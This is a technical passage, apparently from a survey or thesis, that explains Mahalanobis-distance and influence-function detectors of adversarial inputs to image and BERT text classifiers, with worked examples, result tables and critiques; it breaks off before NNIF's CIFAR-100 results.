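The formula is easier to read along the natural axes of the data, the directions in which the representations vary independently. If y_i is the input's displacement from the class mean along axis i, and λ_i is the variance of the data along that axis, the squared distance is Σ y_i²/λ_i, so a given displacement counts for more along an axis where the training data vary less.

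Suppose each representation has two numbers and each class is Gaussian, with negative reviews centred on (0, 0) and positive reviews on (6, 0). Within each class, the variance is 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. Reviews at (2, 0) and (0, 2) are the same straight-line distance from the negative mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances from it are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. About 61% of negative reviews would have a Mahalanobis distance at least as large as that of (2, 0), but only about one in 3,000 would have one at least as large as that of (0, 2). The table adds three more positions and the softmax probability from the same two Gaussians if the classes are equally common.

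| Position | Squared distance to negative | Squared distance to positive | Probability of the predicted class | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 9 | 0.989 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 4 | 0.818 | −1 |
| (0, 2) | 16 | 25 | 0.989 | −16 |
| (2.9, 0) | 2.10 | 2.40 | 0.537 | −2.10 |
| (3.1, 0) | 2.40 | 2.10 | 0.537 | −2.10 |

The softmax assigns the same confidence to (0, 2) as to the centre of the negative class, because the second axis does not help to separate the classes. Since output probabilities can be high even for inputs unlike anything in the training data, Lee and colleagues measure distance among the representations instead.

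The score can also stay the same when a review's label changes. Moving a review from (2.9, 0) to (3.1, 0) changes its label from negative to positive, but doesn't change the score because the detector now measures the distance to the positive class mean instead of the negative one.

### Input noise and the feature ensemble

Lee and colleagues improved the basic score in two ways. Before scoring an image, they change every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the score:

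x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓM(x)).

This resembles a one-step gradient attack, except that it makes the input look more normal to the detector instead of raising the classifier's error. In their experiments, it widened the gap between normal and abnormal images, though they do not explain why. They call the change noise, but a reviewer objected that it is not random. They chose ε from eleven values, including zero, by testing each on held-out images.

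The other addition, the feature ensemble, computes a separate score M_ℓ at several layers, each with its own class means and covariance matrix. The final score is the weighted sum Σ α_ℓ M_ℓ. A logistic regression learns the weights α_ℓ from labelled examples, as in the LID detector of Ma and colleagues. In a DenseNet, one of the two image networks tested, some earlier layers separated abnormal images better than the last layer did for two out-of-distribution data sets and one of the attacks.

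Lee and colleagues measured what each addition contributes by training a ResNet, another image network, on the CIFAR-10 photographs and testing whether the detector could reject images of house numbers. The middle column gives the share of house-number images rejected when the threshold accepts 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Score | House numbers rejected | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 32.47% | 0.899 |
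| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 54.51% | 0.939 |
| With input noise | 92.26% | 0.983 |
| With feature ensemble | 91.45% | 0.984 |
| With both | 96.42% | 0.991 |

Either addition alone brings most of the gain. These figures depend on having examples of the inputs the detector should reject, since Lee and colleagues tuned ε and the layer weights on 1,000 photographs and 1,000 house numbers. When they tuned them on photographs and one-step adversarial images instead, the full method rejected only 75.8% of the house numbers. A reviewer wrote that using advance knowledge of the abnormal data reduces detection to a two-class problem, and wanted the paper to emphasise the tests without that knowledge.

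### Results on adversarial images

To detect attacks, Lee and colleagues trained the logistic regression on a tenth of the test images. They also included images with random noise in the training data, as Ma and colleagues did. The table gives AUCs for the ResNet on CIFAR-10. In the last two columns, the one-step attack was the only attack in the detectors' training data.

| Attack | LID | Mahalanobis | LID, trained on one-step attack | Mahalanobis, trained on one-step attack |
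|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Many gradient steps | 0.963 | 0.996 | 0.954 | 0.989 |
| DeepFool (shortest route across the boundary) | 0.885 | 0.916 | 0.719 | 0.781 |
| Carlini–Wagner (numerical optimisation) | 0.822 | 0.958 | 0.775 | 0.939 |

The largest improvement over LID is on the Carlini–Wagner attack, where the AUC rises from 0.822 to 0.958. (The paper's results table lists these numbers as AUCs, but its introduction presents nearly the same two numbers as true negative rates.) This attack made the smallest changes of the four. Its largest pixel change averaged 0.08, compared with at least 0.25 for the others, so something other than the size of the change must make its images detectable.

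With a DenseNet on the same photographs, however, LID did slightly better than Mahalanobis distance against DeepFool, at 0.851 to 0.834. A reviewer expected the results on attacks not to hold for long, but thought the detector would probably be harder to fool than earlier ones because an attacker would have to satisfy conditions at several layers.

### Why the distance works on images

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, asked why the method performs so well when its main assumption, that all classes share a covariance matrix, is implausible. A softmax classifier compares a representation with its weight vectors largely by angle, so the classes tend to spread outward from the centre like the spokes of a wheel, and classes that stretch in different directions cannot share a covariance matrix. In a digit classifier with two units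 in its last hidden layer, the shared matrix visibly did not match the shapes of the classes.

They suspected that the useful signal lay in directions that hardly matter for classification. To test this, they took the 512-dimensional last hidden layer of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and ordered its natural axes by how much the training data vary along them. A simple classifier that used only the nine axes with the most variance was correct 94.1% of the time, the same as with all 512. With only the other 503 axes, its accuracy fell to 20.5%.

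The pattern was almost reversed for detection. The table gives the AUC for separating house numbers from photographs, using only the last layer and no input noise.

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full Mahalanobis distance | 0.939 |
| Nine axes with the most variance | 0.881 |
| Other 503 axes | 0.941 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the mean of all classes together | 0.939 |
| Straight-line distance from the mean | 0.893 |

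The low-variance axes alone detect adversarial images as well as the full distance does. Dividing by the variance λ_i makes small displacements along these axes count, whereas they barely affect straight-line distance. Adversarial images also spread more widely along these axes than normal images do. In the worked example, (0, 2) is displaced along such an axis, which doesn't affect its label but gives it a very low score.

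The fourth row of the table comes from a version that ignores the labels and fits one Gaussian to all the training data. It does no worse here than the version that uses them, so the score probably does not work for the reason Lee and colleagues gave when they derived it from a classifier. This result may also explain why their detection remained good even after they replaced some of the training labels with random ones, since a corrupted class mean does little harm if the overall mean works about as well.

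The version without labels usually detected attacks almost as well as the original. For the Carlini–Wagner attack on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, its AUC was 0.958, compared with 0.959 for the original. But for DeepFool on CIFAR-100, its AUC was only 0.735, compared with 0.853 for the original, so the class means clearly helped there. Kamoi and Kobayashi call their version competitive, which is fair on average.

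They also combined their score with ODIN, a detector based on softmax probabilities. The combination was better at recognising out-of-distribution images, as expected if the two detectors use different information. For adversarial images, the combined detector was more fragile when the test data differed from the training data. Attacks manipulate the output probabilities directly, so those probabilities are poor evidence for detecting them.

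### Adapting the score to text

Tonni and Dras compute the class statistics from their BERT classifier's representations and score each original text and its adversarial version. They then train a logistic regression to tell the two groups apart. They leave out the input noise because it suits continuous images and has no obvious equivalent for words. A detector could instead add the noise to the word vectors, which are continuous. The altered vectors would not correspond to any real sentence, but the detector would only need to score them. In the image experiment, the ensemble without noise rejected only about five percentage points fewer house numbers than the full method, so leaving it out may weaken detection only slightly.

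It is unclear whether Tonni and Dras use a separate covariance matrix for each class. They write that they compute a mean and covariance for each class, but their formula contains a single covariance matrix, as in the original method. With separate matrices, the density of each class would also depend on how widely that class spreads, and the formula has no term for this, so a shared matrix is the more natural reading. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mmahalanobis*, part of a software library for detecting unusual inputs, also uses one shared matrix per layer.

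It is also unclear which layers the ensemble includes. Tonni and Dras refer to "all hidden layers", which seems to include the twelve layers of BERT. But they also say that the image network had many more layers in its ensemble than theirs, and wonder whether adding dense layers to the target model would help. This suggests that their ensemble used only the layers they had placed on top of BERT. If so, it had only two distinct representations, one from each dense layer, because dropout normally does nothing after training.

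Whichever layers they used, the ensemble made a large difference to detection accuracy.

| Task and attack | Last hidden layer only | Feature ensemble | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, character | 59.67% | 91.67% | 32.0 |
| IMDB, word | 53.60% | 81.47% | 27.9 |
| MultiNLI, character | 51.72% | 69.72% | 18.0 |
| MultiNLI, word | 49.83% | 62.12% | 12.3 |

On MultiNLI's inference pairs, the last layer alone is no better than guessing. Random guesses on 2,000 texts would score between about 47.8% and 52.2% in 95 of 100 trials, and both MultiNLI figures are within that range. On reviews with replaced words, the last layer scores only slightly above that range.

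Tonni and Dras compare this with the ensemble's benefit for images. However, the closest image experiment used house numbers rather than attacks, and the last layer alone still achieved an AUC of 0.939. The last layer therefore fails much more severely on text.

### Why the last layer alone fails on text

The blind spot in the worked example partly explains this. Altered texts tend to lie just beyond the decision boundary, and many of their originals probably lie just on the other side. Both are then about equally far from the closest class mean, like the reviews at (2.9, 0) and (3.1, 0).

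This argument applies only to the directions that separate the classes. In the last hidden layer, a two-class softmax uses one direction, the difference between its two weight vectors, and a three-class softmax uses at most two. An adversarial text could still differ from normal text in the remaining 760 or more directions, and for images, most of the detection signal comes from such directions.

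Text attacks may disturb the low-variance axes less than image attacks do. An attack on an image adds a faint pattern that real photographs do not contain, whereas a synonym is an ordinary word that BERT has seen in many other texts. Misspellings are more like image noise, and the last layer detects them somewhat better than synonyms, at least on reviews. Repeating Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment on the BERT classifier would test this explanation. If it is right, adversarial texts should spread no more widely than normal ones along the low-variance axes.

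The Gaussian assumption may also fail in a way that hides adversarial texts. If the representations of a class are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, their mean is at the centre, where there are no data, and the variance is 0.5 along each axis. Every normal point then has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1/0.5 = 2, while an abnormal point at the centre has a distance of 0, the best possible score. A nearest-neighbour measure would detect the abnormal point because it is far from all the data.

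The results of Liu and colleagues point towards this second problem. With BERT alone, their detector MDRE also relies on a single number, a nearest-neighbour distance, yet it reached about 89% accuracy on misspelt reviews and 75% on reviews with replaced words, compared with 60% and 54% for the last-layer Mahalanobis score. The comparison is not exact, because they had more than twice as many misspelt reviews to train on and apparently measured the distance in a second copy of BERT, where the altered texts need not lie so close to the boundary. Even so, a gap this large suggests that one representation can contain a usable signal that the distance to a class mean does not capture.

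A shortage of training data is a less likely cause, because the last layer does worse on MultiNLI than on IMDB even though MultiNLI has almost 16 times as many training examples. A shortage could matter because the shared covariance matrix for 768 dimensions has 295,296 distinct entries to estimate, and inverting it magnifies any error in the smallest variances.

### What the ensemble adds

A logistic regression can only choose a threshold when it has one score, but with scores from several layers it can also compare them. The following example uses four invented texts, each scored at two layers.

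| Text | Earlier layer | Last layer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, typical style | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Adversarial, typical style | −14 | −10 | −4 |
| Normal, unusual style | −30 | −30 | 0 |
| Adversarial, unusual style | −34 | −30 | −4 |

The last layer's score is useless by itself. No threshold on the earlier layer's score classifies all four texts correctly, because style affects that score more than the attack does. Subtracting one layer's score from the other's removes the effect of style and separates the groups perfectly. An ensemble of layers can therefore work well even if no single layer does.

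If the ensemble included BERT's own layers, it should help with misspellings because the early layers have had little chance to combine the fragments of a misspelt word into a familiar meaning. This would fit the larger gains against the character attack on both tasks. If the ensemble used only the two dense layers, both scores come from the same BERT output, and the improvement must come from information that the first dense layer keeps and the second loses. A gain of 32 points is easier to explain if the ensemble included BERT's layers, but the published figures do not show which layers it used. Work on out-of-distribution text also favours using the whole network. *Beyond Mahalanobis Distance for Textual OOD Detection* uses all hidden layers and replaces the distance with a measure called data depth.

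The ablation changes both the number of layers and the number of features the supervised classifier can train on. A reviewer had already similarly asked how much of the image results was due to the distance, the choice of representation, the ensemble or the logistic regression. Summing the layer scores with equal weights, without training on any attack, would help separate these effects. The pytorch-ood implementation would suit this test because it adds no input noise and requires the user to set the layer weights.

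## Influence functions: which training examples drive a prediction

Influence functions estimate which training examples led the model to its answer, whereas nearest-neighbour measures and the Mahalanobis distance describe only where an input lies among the training data. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s, and Koh and Liang (2017) applied them to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. For a given test input, the method gives each training example a score that estimates how the model's loss on that input, a measure of how wrong its answer is, would change if the example had slightly more weight in training. NNIF, the second detector that Tonni and Dras adapted to text, checks whether the training examples with the most extreme scores are also near neighbours of the input.

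### Deriving the score

Leave-one-out retraining measures a training example's effect directly by deleting the example, training the model again and comparing the two losses. Doing this for each of 20,000 film reviews would take 20,000 training runs. Koh and Liang replace the deletion with a very small change in the example's weight, whose effect they calculate using derivatives, without retraining.

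Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z of a model with parameters θ. Training on n examples finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(z_i, θ). Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that the parameters minimise R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. The gradient must be zero at the new minimum θ_ε:

∇R(θ_ε) + ε∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0.

Write Δ for the parameter change θ_ε − θ̂. When ε is small, so is Δ, and the first term is approximately ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R at θ̂, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Because θ̂ was the old minimum, ∇R(θ̂) is zero. In the second term, replacing θ_ε with θ̂ makes a difference only of order ε², which the approximation ignores. This leaves HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, so

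Δ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The chain rule converts the parameter change into a change in the loss on the test input. Per unit of extra weight, that change is the influence score:

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

An example z is helpful if its score is negative, meaning that extra weight on z would lower the test loss, and harmful if its score is positive. Deleting z is equivalent to setting ε = −1/n, so the predicted change in test loss is −I/n.

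### A case with one parameter

Suppose the training data are the numbers 0, 1 and 5, the model is a single number θ, and the loss on an example z is half the squared error, ½(θ − z)². The θ that minimises the average training loss is the mean, 2. The gradient for an example is θ − z, and the Hessian is 1. For a test point of 3, the gradient is 2 − 3 = −1, so the score of each training example z is −(−1) · 1 · (2 − z) = 2 − z.

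| Training example | Influence score | Predicted change in test loss if deleted | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 (harmful) | −0.67 | −0.50 |
| 1 | +1 (harmful) | −0.33 | −0.375 |
| 5 | −3 (helpful) | +1.00 | +2.625 |

The training example 5 raises the mean towards the test point, while 0 and 1 lower it. The predicted effects have the right signs and the right order, but the one for 5 is much too small because deleting a third of the data is a large change and the approximation assumes that the loss changes linearly throughout.

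Influence depends on more than distance, since examples 1 and 5 are both two units from the test point, yet example 1 is harmful and example 5 is the most helpful of all.

### Influence and nearness

Koh and Liang work out the difference for logistic regression. With labels y of +1 or −1 and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), the score is

−y_test · y · σ(−y_test θᵀx_test) · σ(−y θᵀx) · x_testᵀ H⁻¹ x.

The factor σ(−y θᵀx) is the probability the model gives to the wrong label for the training example, so examples the model fits badly have more influence than those it fits well. The inverse Hessian acts much like the inverse covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis distance, giving more weight to directions in which the training data vary little. The model can change along these directions without raising its loss on many other examples.

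As a result, a training example can make a prediction worse even when it has the same label as the test input. In a model that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, some training 7s made a test 7 harder to recognise. In a network that distinguished dogs from fish, a picture of a dog was among the training examples that most helped to classify a fish correctly.

The influence score also depends on which label the test loss uses. The true label is unavailable during detection, so a detector has to use the predicted one. In a two-class softmax model, the loss gradients for the two labels point in exactly opposite directions, so switching the label swaps the helpful and harmful examples. For an attacked review, the "helpful" examples are therefore the ones that support the wrong answer. Natural language inference has three classes, so switching the label does not simply swap the two groups.

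### LiSSA: avoiding the inverse Hessian

Computing the formula directly is impractical for a large network. With n training examples and p parameters, the Hessian has p² entries, and forming and inverting it takes on the order of np² + p³ operations. Even a BERT with most of its layers frozen can have 14.7 million trainable parameters. Its Hessian would have about 216 trillion entries and take up about 860 terabytes at four bytes per entry.

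The calculation needs only the product H⁻¹v, where v = ∇L(z_test, θ̂), not H⁻¹ itself. A program can also multiply the Hessian H by a vector u without constructing the full matrix. The product Hu is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in direction u, and it takes about as long to compute as a gradient.

The remaining step uses a series for the inverse:

H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …

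With a single parameter and H = 0.5, the partial sums are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching the correct value of 2. LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm), which Koh and Liang adapted from Naman Agarwal and co-workers (2016), evaluates this series on random samples:

1. Start with the estimate u₀ = v.
2. Draw a random training example z and set u_j = v + u_{j−1} − ∇²L(z, θ̂)u_{j−1}.
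3. Repeat the second step until the estimate settles.
4. Average the results of several independent runs.

The final u approximates H⁻¹v. The program computes u once for each test input, then scores every training example as −u · ∇L(z_i, θ̂). On a data set of 55,000 handwritten digits, ten runs of 5,000 steps gave accurate scores for logistic regression.

The series converges only if the curvature is positive and not too large in every direction. Scaling down the loss reduces curvature that is too large. Neural networks can have zero or negative curvature in some directions, so implementations add a damping term λ to the diagonal of H. Koh and Liang tested the damped estimate on an image network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished converging. For the 100 most influential training images, the predicted and actual effects of deletion had a correlation of 0.86.

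### FastIF and methods for larger models

Computing the scores for a single input can still take hours. In *FastIF*, Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020) used a BERT natural-language-inference model with its first nine layers frozen and about 390,000 MultiNLI training pairs. Finding the most influential pairs for one test input took more than two hours. Scoring only the input's 1,000 nearest neighbours in the model's final representation cut this to about 11 minutes. Running LiSSA with very small samples then cut it to 3 minutes, and dividing the work among four graphics processors cut it to 1.5 minutes.

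The shortcut finds only the influential examples that are near neighbours, and many are not. The nearest 5,000 pairs included about 20% of the most influential ones, and the nearest 50,000 included close to 60%. Random selections of the same sizes would have included roughly 1.5% and 15%. Nearness therefore helps to find influential examples, but the search misses most of them unless the neighbourhood is very large. This makes the shortcut risky for a detector that compares influence with nearness, because it would leave out influential examples that lie far from the input.

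Methods for large language models approximate the Hessian once and reuse it for every input, whereas LiSSA starts afresh each time. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, compare three of them:

- GradSim leaves the Hessian out and measures how similar the gradients of the training example and the test input are, after compressing both.
- TrackStar replaces the Hessian with a matrix that records how the entries of the compressed gradients vary together.
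- K-FAC approximates the Hessian of each linear layer by a product of two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the full block has about 348 billion entries, while the two small matrices have 1.2 million between them.

### Testing influence on BERT

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, tested whether influence scores are meaningful for text classifiers. They fine-tuned the last four layers of BERT-base on 10,000 short film-review sentences from SST-2 and, separately, on 10,000 MultiNLI pairs. For MultiNLI, they merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single label, "non-entailment". The models reached 89.6% accuracy on SST-2 and 84.6% on MultiNLI. Even with LiSSA and these small training sets, scoring all the training examples for one input took about ten minutes on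 one graphics card. At that rate, processing the 10,000 texts in one of Tonni and Dras's larger collections would take 69 days.

The explained predictions were for 50 review sentences and 30 inference pairs. The pairs came from HANS, a diagnostic dataset in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Models that rely on shared words tend to label all of these pairs "entailment", although half are non-entailments.

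Han and colleagues measured the loss against the predicted label and reversed the sign Koh and Liang used, so a positive score means that a training example supports the prediction. To check the scores, they deleted a tenth of the training data, retrained the model and recorded how its confidence in the original predictions changed. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, over five random seeds.

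| Deleted tenth | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most supporting | −6.00 ± 1.12 | −11.62 ± 2.09 |
| Most opposing | +0.17 ± 0.50 | +2.01 ± 1.44 |
| Scores nearest zero | −1.30 ± 0.54 | +1.01 ± 0.97 |
| Random | −1.67 ± 0.54 | +0.13 ± 1.07 |

Han and colleagues conclude that influence functions behave reliably for BERT on both tasks. This holds for supporting examples, since deleting them lowered confidence far more than deleting random ones. The evidence is weaker for opposing examples. On the inference task, deleting them raised confidence only slightly more than deleting examples with scores near zero. The test also deletes 1,000 examples at a time, so it provides little evidence about whether the ten highest-ranked examples are the most influential.

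### Influence and word saliency

A more common way to explain a text classifier is to score the input words. Han and colleagues compute a word's saliency as −∇L · e, where e is the word's vector and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to e. A positive score means the word supports the prediction, and a negative score means it counts against the prediction. They ran two experiments to test whether saliency and influence agree.

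In the first, they took the most positively salient word of each test input and looked up the training examples that contained it and had the predicted label. In sentiment analysis, these examples had higher influence than those containing a word of median or negative saliency. For example, if the model calls a review positive because of "loving", training reviews that contain "loving" tend to support that prediction. The pattern was the opposite in inference.

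In the second experiment, the researchers removed one word from the input, recomputed the scores and counted how many of the most influential training examples stayed in the top 0.1% (ten examples) and the top 1% (100 examples).

| Saliency of removed word | Sentiment, top 0.1% | Sentiment, top 1% | Inference, top 0.1% | Inference, top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most positive | 65.2% | 72.0% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
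| Median | 84.2% | 89.1% | 79.3% | 84.0% |
| Most negative | 75.6% | 82.4% | 33.0% | 40.9% |

Removing the word that most supports the prediction should change the list of influential training examples the most. It does in sentiment analysis, but in natural language inference, removing the word that most opposes the prediction changes the list more. Han and colleagues argue that this is because sentiment often depends on single words, whereas inference depends on how words in the premise relate to words in the hypothesis, which word-by-word scores cannot express.

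In their example, the premise is a passive sentence about a secretary encouraging a manager, and the hypothesis is its active version. The training pair that most supports the prediction has "Because you're having fun" as both premise and hypothesis. In other influential pairs, the hypothesis repeats most of the premise's words in a different order. These pairs resemble the test input in the overlap between premise and hypothesis, not in vocabulary.

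To measure how overlap varies with influence, Han and colleagues fitted the curve overlap = a·s² + b·s + c, where s is a training pair's influence score. A large positive a means that pairs at both extremes of influence have especially high overlap. The average a was 0.0033 for HANS pairs, whether the model predicted entailment or non-entailment, but only 0.00065 for 50 ordinary MultiNLI pairs. When they negated the hypotheses of the HANS entailment pairs, the coefficient for overlap fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053, while the coefficient for negation words rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027.

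Han and colleagues compared influence with saliency in inference on only 30 pairs, all from a collection built to provoke reliance on overlap. The figure for ordinary pairs is lower, so saliency and influence may disagree less on them.

### The case that influence estimates are fragile

The derivation assumes a loss with a single minimum and a model that has reached it. Neural networks usually satisfy neither condition. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence scores with the results of retraining, using image networks and a small network that classifies iris flowers. They measured agreement mainly by rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

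The iris experiment used the exact Hessian, so LiSSA introduced no error. Training without weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, lowered the rank correlation from 0.97 to 0.51. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered it from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. On handwritten digits, the correlation fell from 0.87 for a small network to 0.22 for a 50-layer ResNet. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, it was below 0.15.

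The agreement also varied between test images, from 0.38 to 0.92 for the small digit network. Scores at the top of the influence list matched retraining much better than scores lower down, so the mismatch may matter less for a detector that uses only the top scores. Basu and colleagues did not test text models.

They raise another possible explanation for their ImageNet result. When they trained the network for two more passes over all the data, with nothing deleted, the loss on one test image changed by 0.679. Deleting one photograph out of 1.2 million is unlikely to change the loss by nearly as much, so the changes they measured by retraining, which were meant to serve as the correct answer, were mostly noise.

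### The reply: a different question

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch into five parts:

1. Retraining starts from the initial parameters, while the influence formula describes a small move from the trained ones.
2. Damping penalises movement away from the trained parameters.
3. If training stopped early, retraining also continues the unfinished training, as in the ImageNet case.
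4. The formula treats a curved response as a straight line.
5. LiSSA only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

The last two are errors of calculation. The first three arise because the formula estimates a different quantity from the one that retraining measures, and together they accounted for most of the mismatch on every task. In language modelling with a two-layer Transformer (BERT is also a Transformer), unfinished training was the largest source.

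Bae and colleagues call the quantity that influence functions do estimate the proximal Bregman response function. With θ_s for the trained parameters, it is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ D(f(θ, x_i), f(θ_s, x_i)) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ_s‖².

The first term keeps the model's predictions close to what they were, with D measuring how far the output for each training input has moved. The second raises the loss on the example z. The third keeps the parameters close to their trained values. Together, the terms describe how the trained model would change if it were made to unlearn z with as little other change as possible.

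The table gives the rank correlation between influence scores and each candidate for the correct answer, on handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from the start | Retraining from trained parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

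Each correlation is computed from only 20 deleted examples, so values between about −0.44 and 0.44 could be due to chance. But the difference between the first and last columns is far too large to be explained by chance.

The reply suits a detector well, because a detector examines one trained model, and what another training run would have produced doesn't matter. But it doesn't establish that the rankings are always accurate. Rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.77 leave many examples out of order, and Bae and colleagues report no rank correlations for the Transformer.

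### Evidence from language models in 2026

Sindlinger and colleagues tested the reliability of influence scores by changing the training data. They took a grammatical pattern or a fact, removed every sentence in which their filters found it, and trained GPT-2-type models with and without those sentences. They kept the test items that only the model with the full data got right. If influence scores work, the removed sentences should rank highly for those items.

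Results for the largest grammar model, trained on 5.6 billion tokens, depended heavily on the pattern. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential training sentences contained the pattern. The best figure was 51% for both negative polarity items (words such as "anymore" that need a negation) and certain questions. It was 30% for reflexives such as "himself", which a simple keyword search found every time. For facts, the best figure was 35%, or 26% for a model trained on Wikipedia. K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while GradSim was the weakest overall.

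Many of the other highly ranked sentences were related to the test item. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could support "the boy hurt himself". When the test item was a fact, 66% of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France.

These figures come from a setting more favourable than a detector's. The ranking used the difference between a training sentence's influence on the correct test sentence and its influence on a nearly identical incorrect one. For reflexives and negative polarity items, influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough. A detector receives only one version of a text, so it cannot compute this difference. Sindlinger and colleagues also used a single random seed, and they cite Mlodozeniec and co-workers (2025), who showed that the effect of deleting one example is very sensitive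 to chance in retraining.

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) also applies influence functions to grammar, in a model with 67 million parameters. As a check, the researchers trained 270 models with different groups of sentences deleted from the training data. They caution that the scores do not necessarily predict the size of retraining effects. The scores may also miss redundancy, where a model can learn the same thing from several sentences and only deleting all of them makes a difference.

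### Why the ranking matters more than the size

NNIF uses the positions of training examples in the influence list, so it can tolerate some of these errors. Multiplying every score by the same positive number or adding the same constant to each doesn't change the order. Han and colleagues point out that unfinished training may do no more than add such a constant. Scores are often wrong in size even when their order is right. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) reports that adding up the scores of a group of examples tends to understate the group's real effect but still ranks groups well.

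Random sampling in LiSSA does not seem to change the ranking much either. On MultiNLI, Guo and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.995 between the scores from their fast version and the full calculation. This comparison can cover only the neighbours that the fast version scores, and because both methods are approximations, their agreement does not show that either is accurate.

The order must also stay much the same after a harmless edit to a normal text. An attack changes the input, which affects the influence formula only through the factor ∇L(z_test, θ̂). *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) shows for a simple network that a small change to the input alters this factor more when the input has more dimensions. A detector can use this effect only if attacks alter the factor more than harmless edits do.

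In Han and colleagues' word-removal experiment, removing a word of median saliency left about four fifths of the ten most influential training examples in place, in both sentiment analysis and natural language inference. But in inference, removing the word that most opposed the prediction replaced two thirds of them, even though this should have made the model more confident in the same answer. This suggests that a large change in the list of influential examples is weaker evidence of an attack in inference than in sentiment analysis, at least for pairs like those in HANS.

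## NNIF: checking influential examples against near neighbours

*Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes, 2019) introduced NNIF (Nearest Neighbor Influence Functions) for images. The method builds on earlier findings that a nearest-neighbour vote in a network's last hidden layer usually agrees with the network's own output. If a prediction depends on nearby training examples, the examples that help it most should be among the input's near neighbours. An attack has to move the input to a part of representation space where training data favour the wrong label. After such a move, Cohen and colleagues expect the most helpful examples to lie far from the input.

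One CIFAR-10 photograph and its adversarial version illustrate the idea. In a two-dimensional projection of the last hidden layer, the normal photograph's 25 nearest neighbours and 25 most helpful training images lie close together. For the adversarial version, the two groups are far apart.

### The algorithm

Training the detector requires labelled inputs that the target model did not train on. The procedure has five steps:

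1. Attack every held-out input that the target model classifies correctly, and keep both versions.
2. For each version, compute the influence score of every training example.
3. Keep the M most helpful and the M most harmful training examples.
4. Sort all the training examples by their straight-line distance from the input's learned representation. Look up the rank of each of the 2M examples in this order (1 for the nearest neighbour) and its distance.
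5. Train a logistic regression on the four resulting lists: the ranks and distances of the helpful examples, and the ranks and distances of the harmful ones.

For a new input, the detector repeats steps 2 to 4, and the regression turns the lists into a probability that the input is adversarial.

Take two invented reviews, a training set of 1,000 reviews and M = 3.

| | Ordinary review | Altered review |
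|---|---|---|
| Ranks of helpful examples | 2, 11, 5 | 395, 240, 610 |
| Distances to helpful examples | 0.8, 1.3, 1.0 | 4.6, 4.1, 5.2 |
| Ranks of harmful examples | 845, 720, 930 | 510, 880, 690 |
| Distances to harmful examples | 6.3, 6.0, 6.8 | 4.9, 5.9, 5.3 |

Each list is ordered by influence rather than distance, so its first number always belongs to the most helpful or most harmful example. The regression gives each position its own weight, so there are 4M weights for every layer the detector uses, or 12 per layer when M = 3. DkNN counts the labels of the nearest neighbours, whereas NNIF uses labels only indirectly, through the influence scores.

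For both normal and adversarial images, Cohen and colleagues compute the influence scores using the label the network predicts, so the helpful examples for an adversarial image support the wrong label.

Their pseudocode treats the highest scores as the most helpful, but the accompanying formula has a minus sign, which would make those examples the most harmful. The results suggest that only the notation is wrong, because Cohen and colleagues observed that the "harmful" examples never had the same class as the normal image, as expected of examples that count against a correct prediction.

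### Results on images

Cohen and colleagues tested NNIF on ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (house numbers). They split each dataset into 49,000 training images, 1,000 validation images for training the detector and 10,000 test images. They compared NNIF with DkNN, LID and Mahalanobis distance, and turned DkNN into a detector by training a logistic regression on its scores.

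The adversarial images came from six attacks. The table gives the AUCs for CIFAR-100, where the detectors differ most. DkNN uses only the last hidden layer because it did very poorly when it used all the layers. The other three detectors use all of them.

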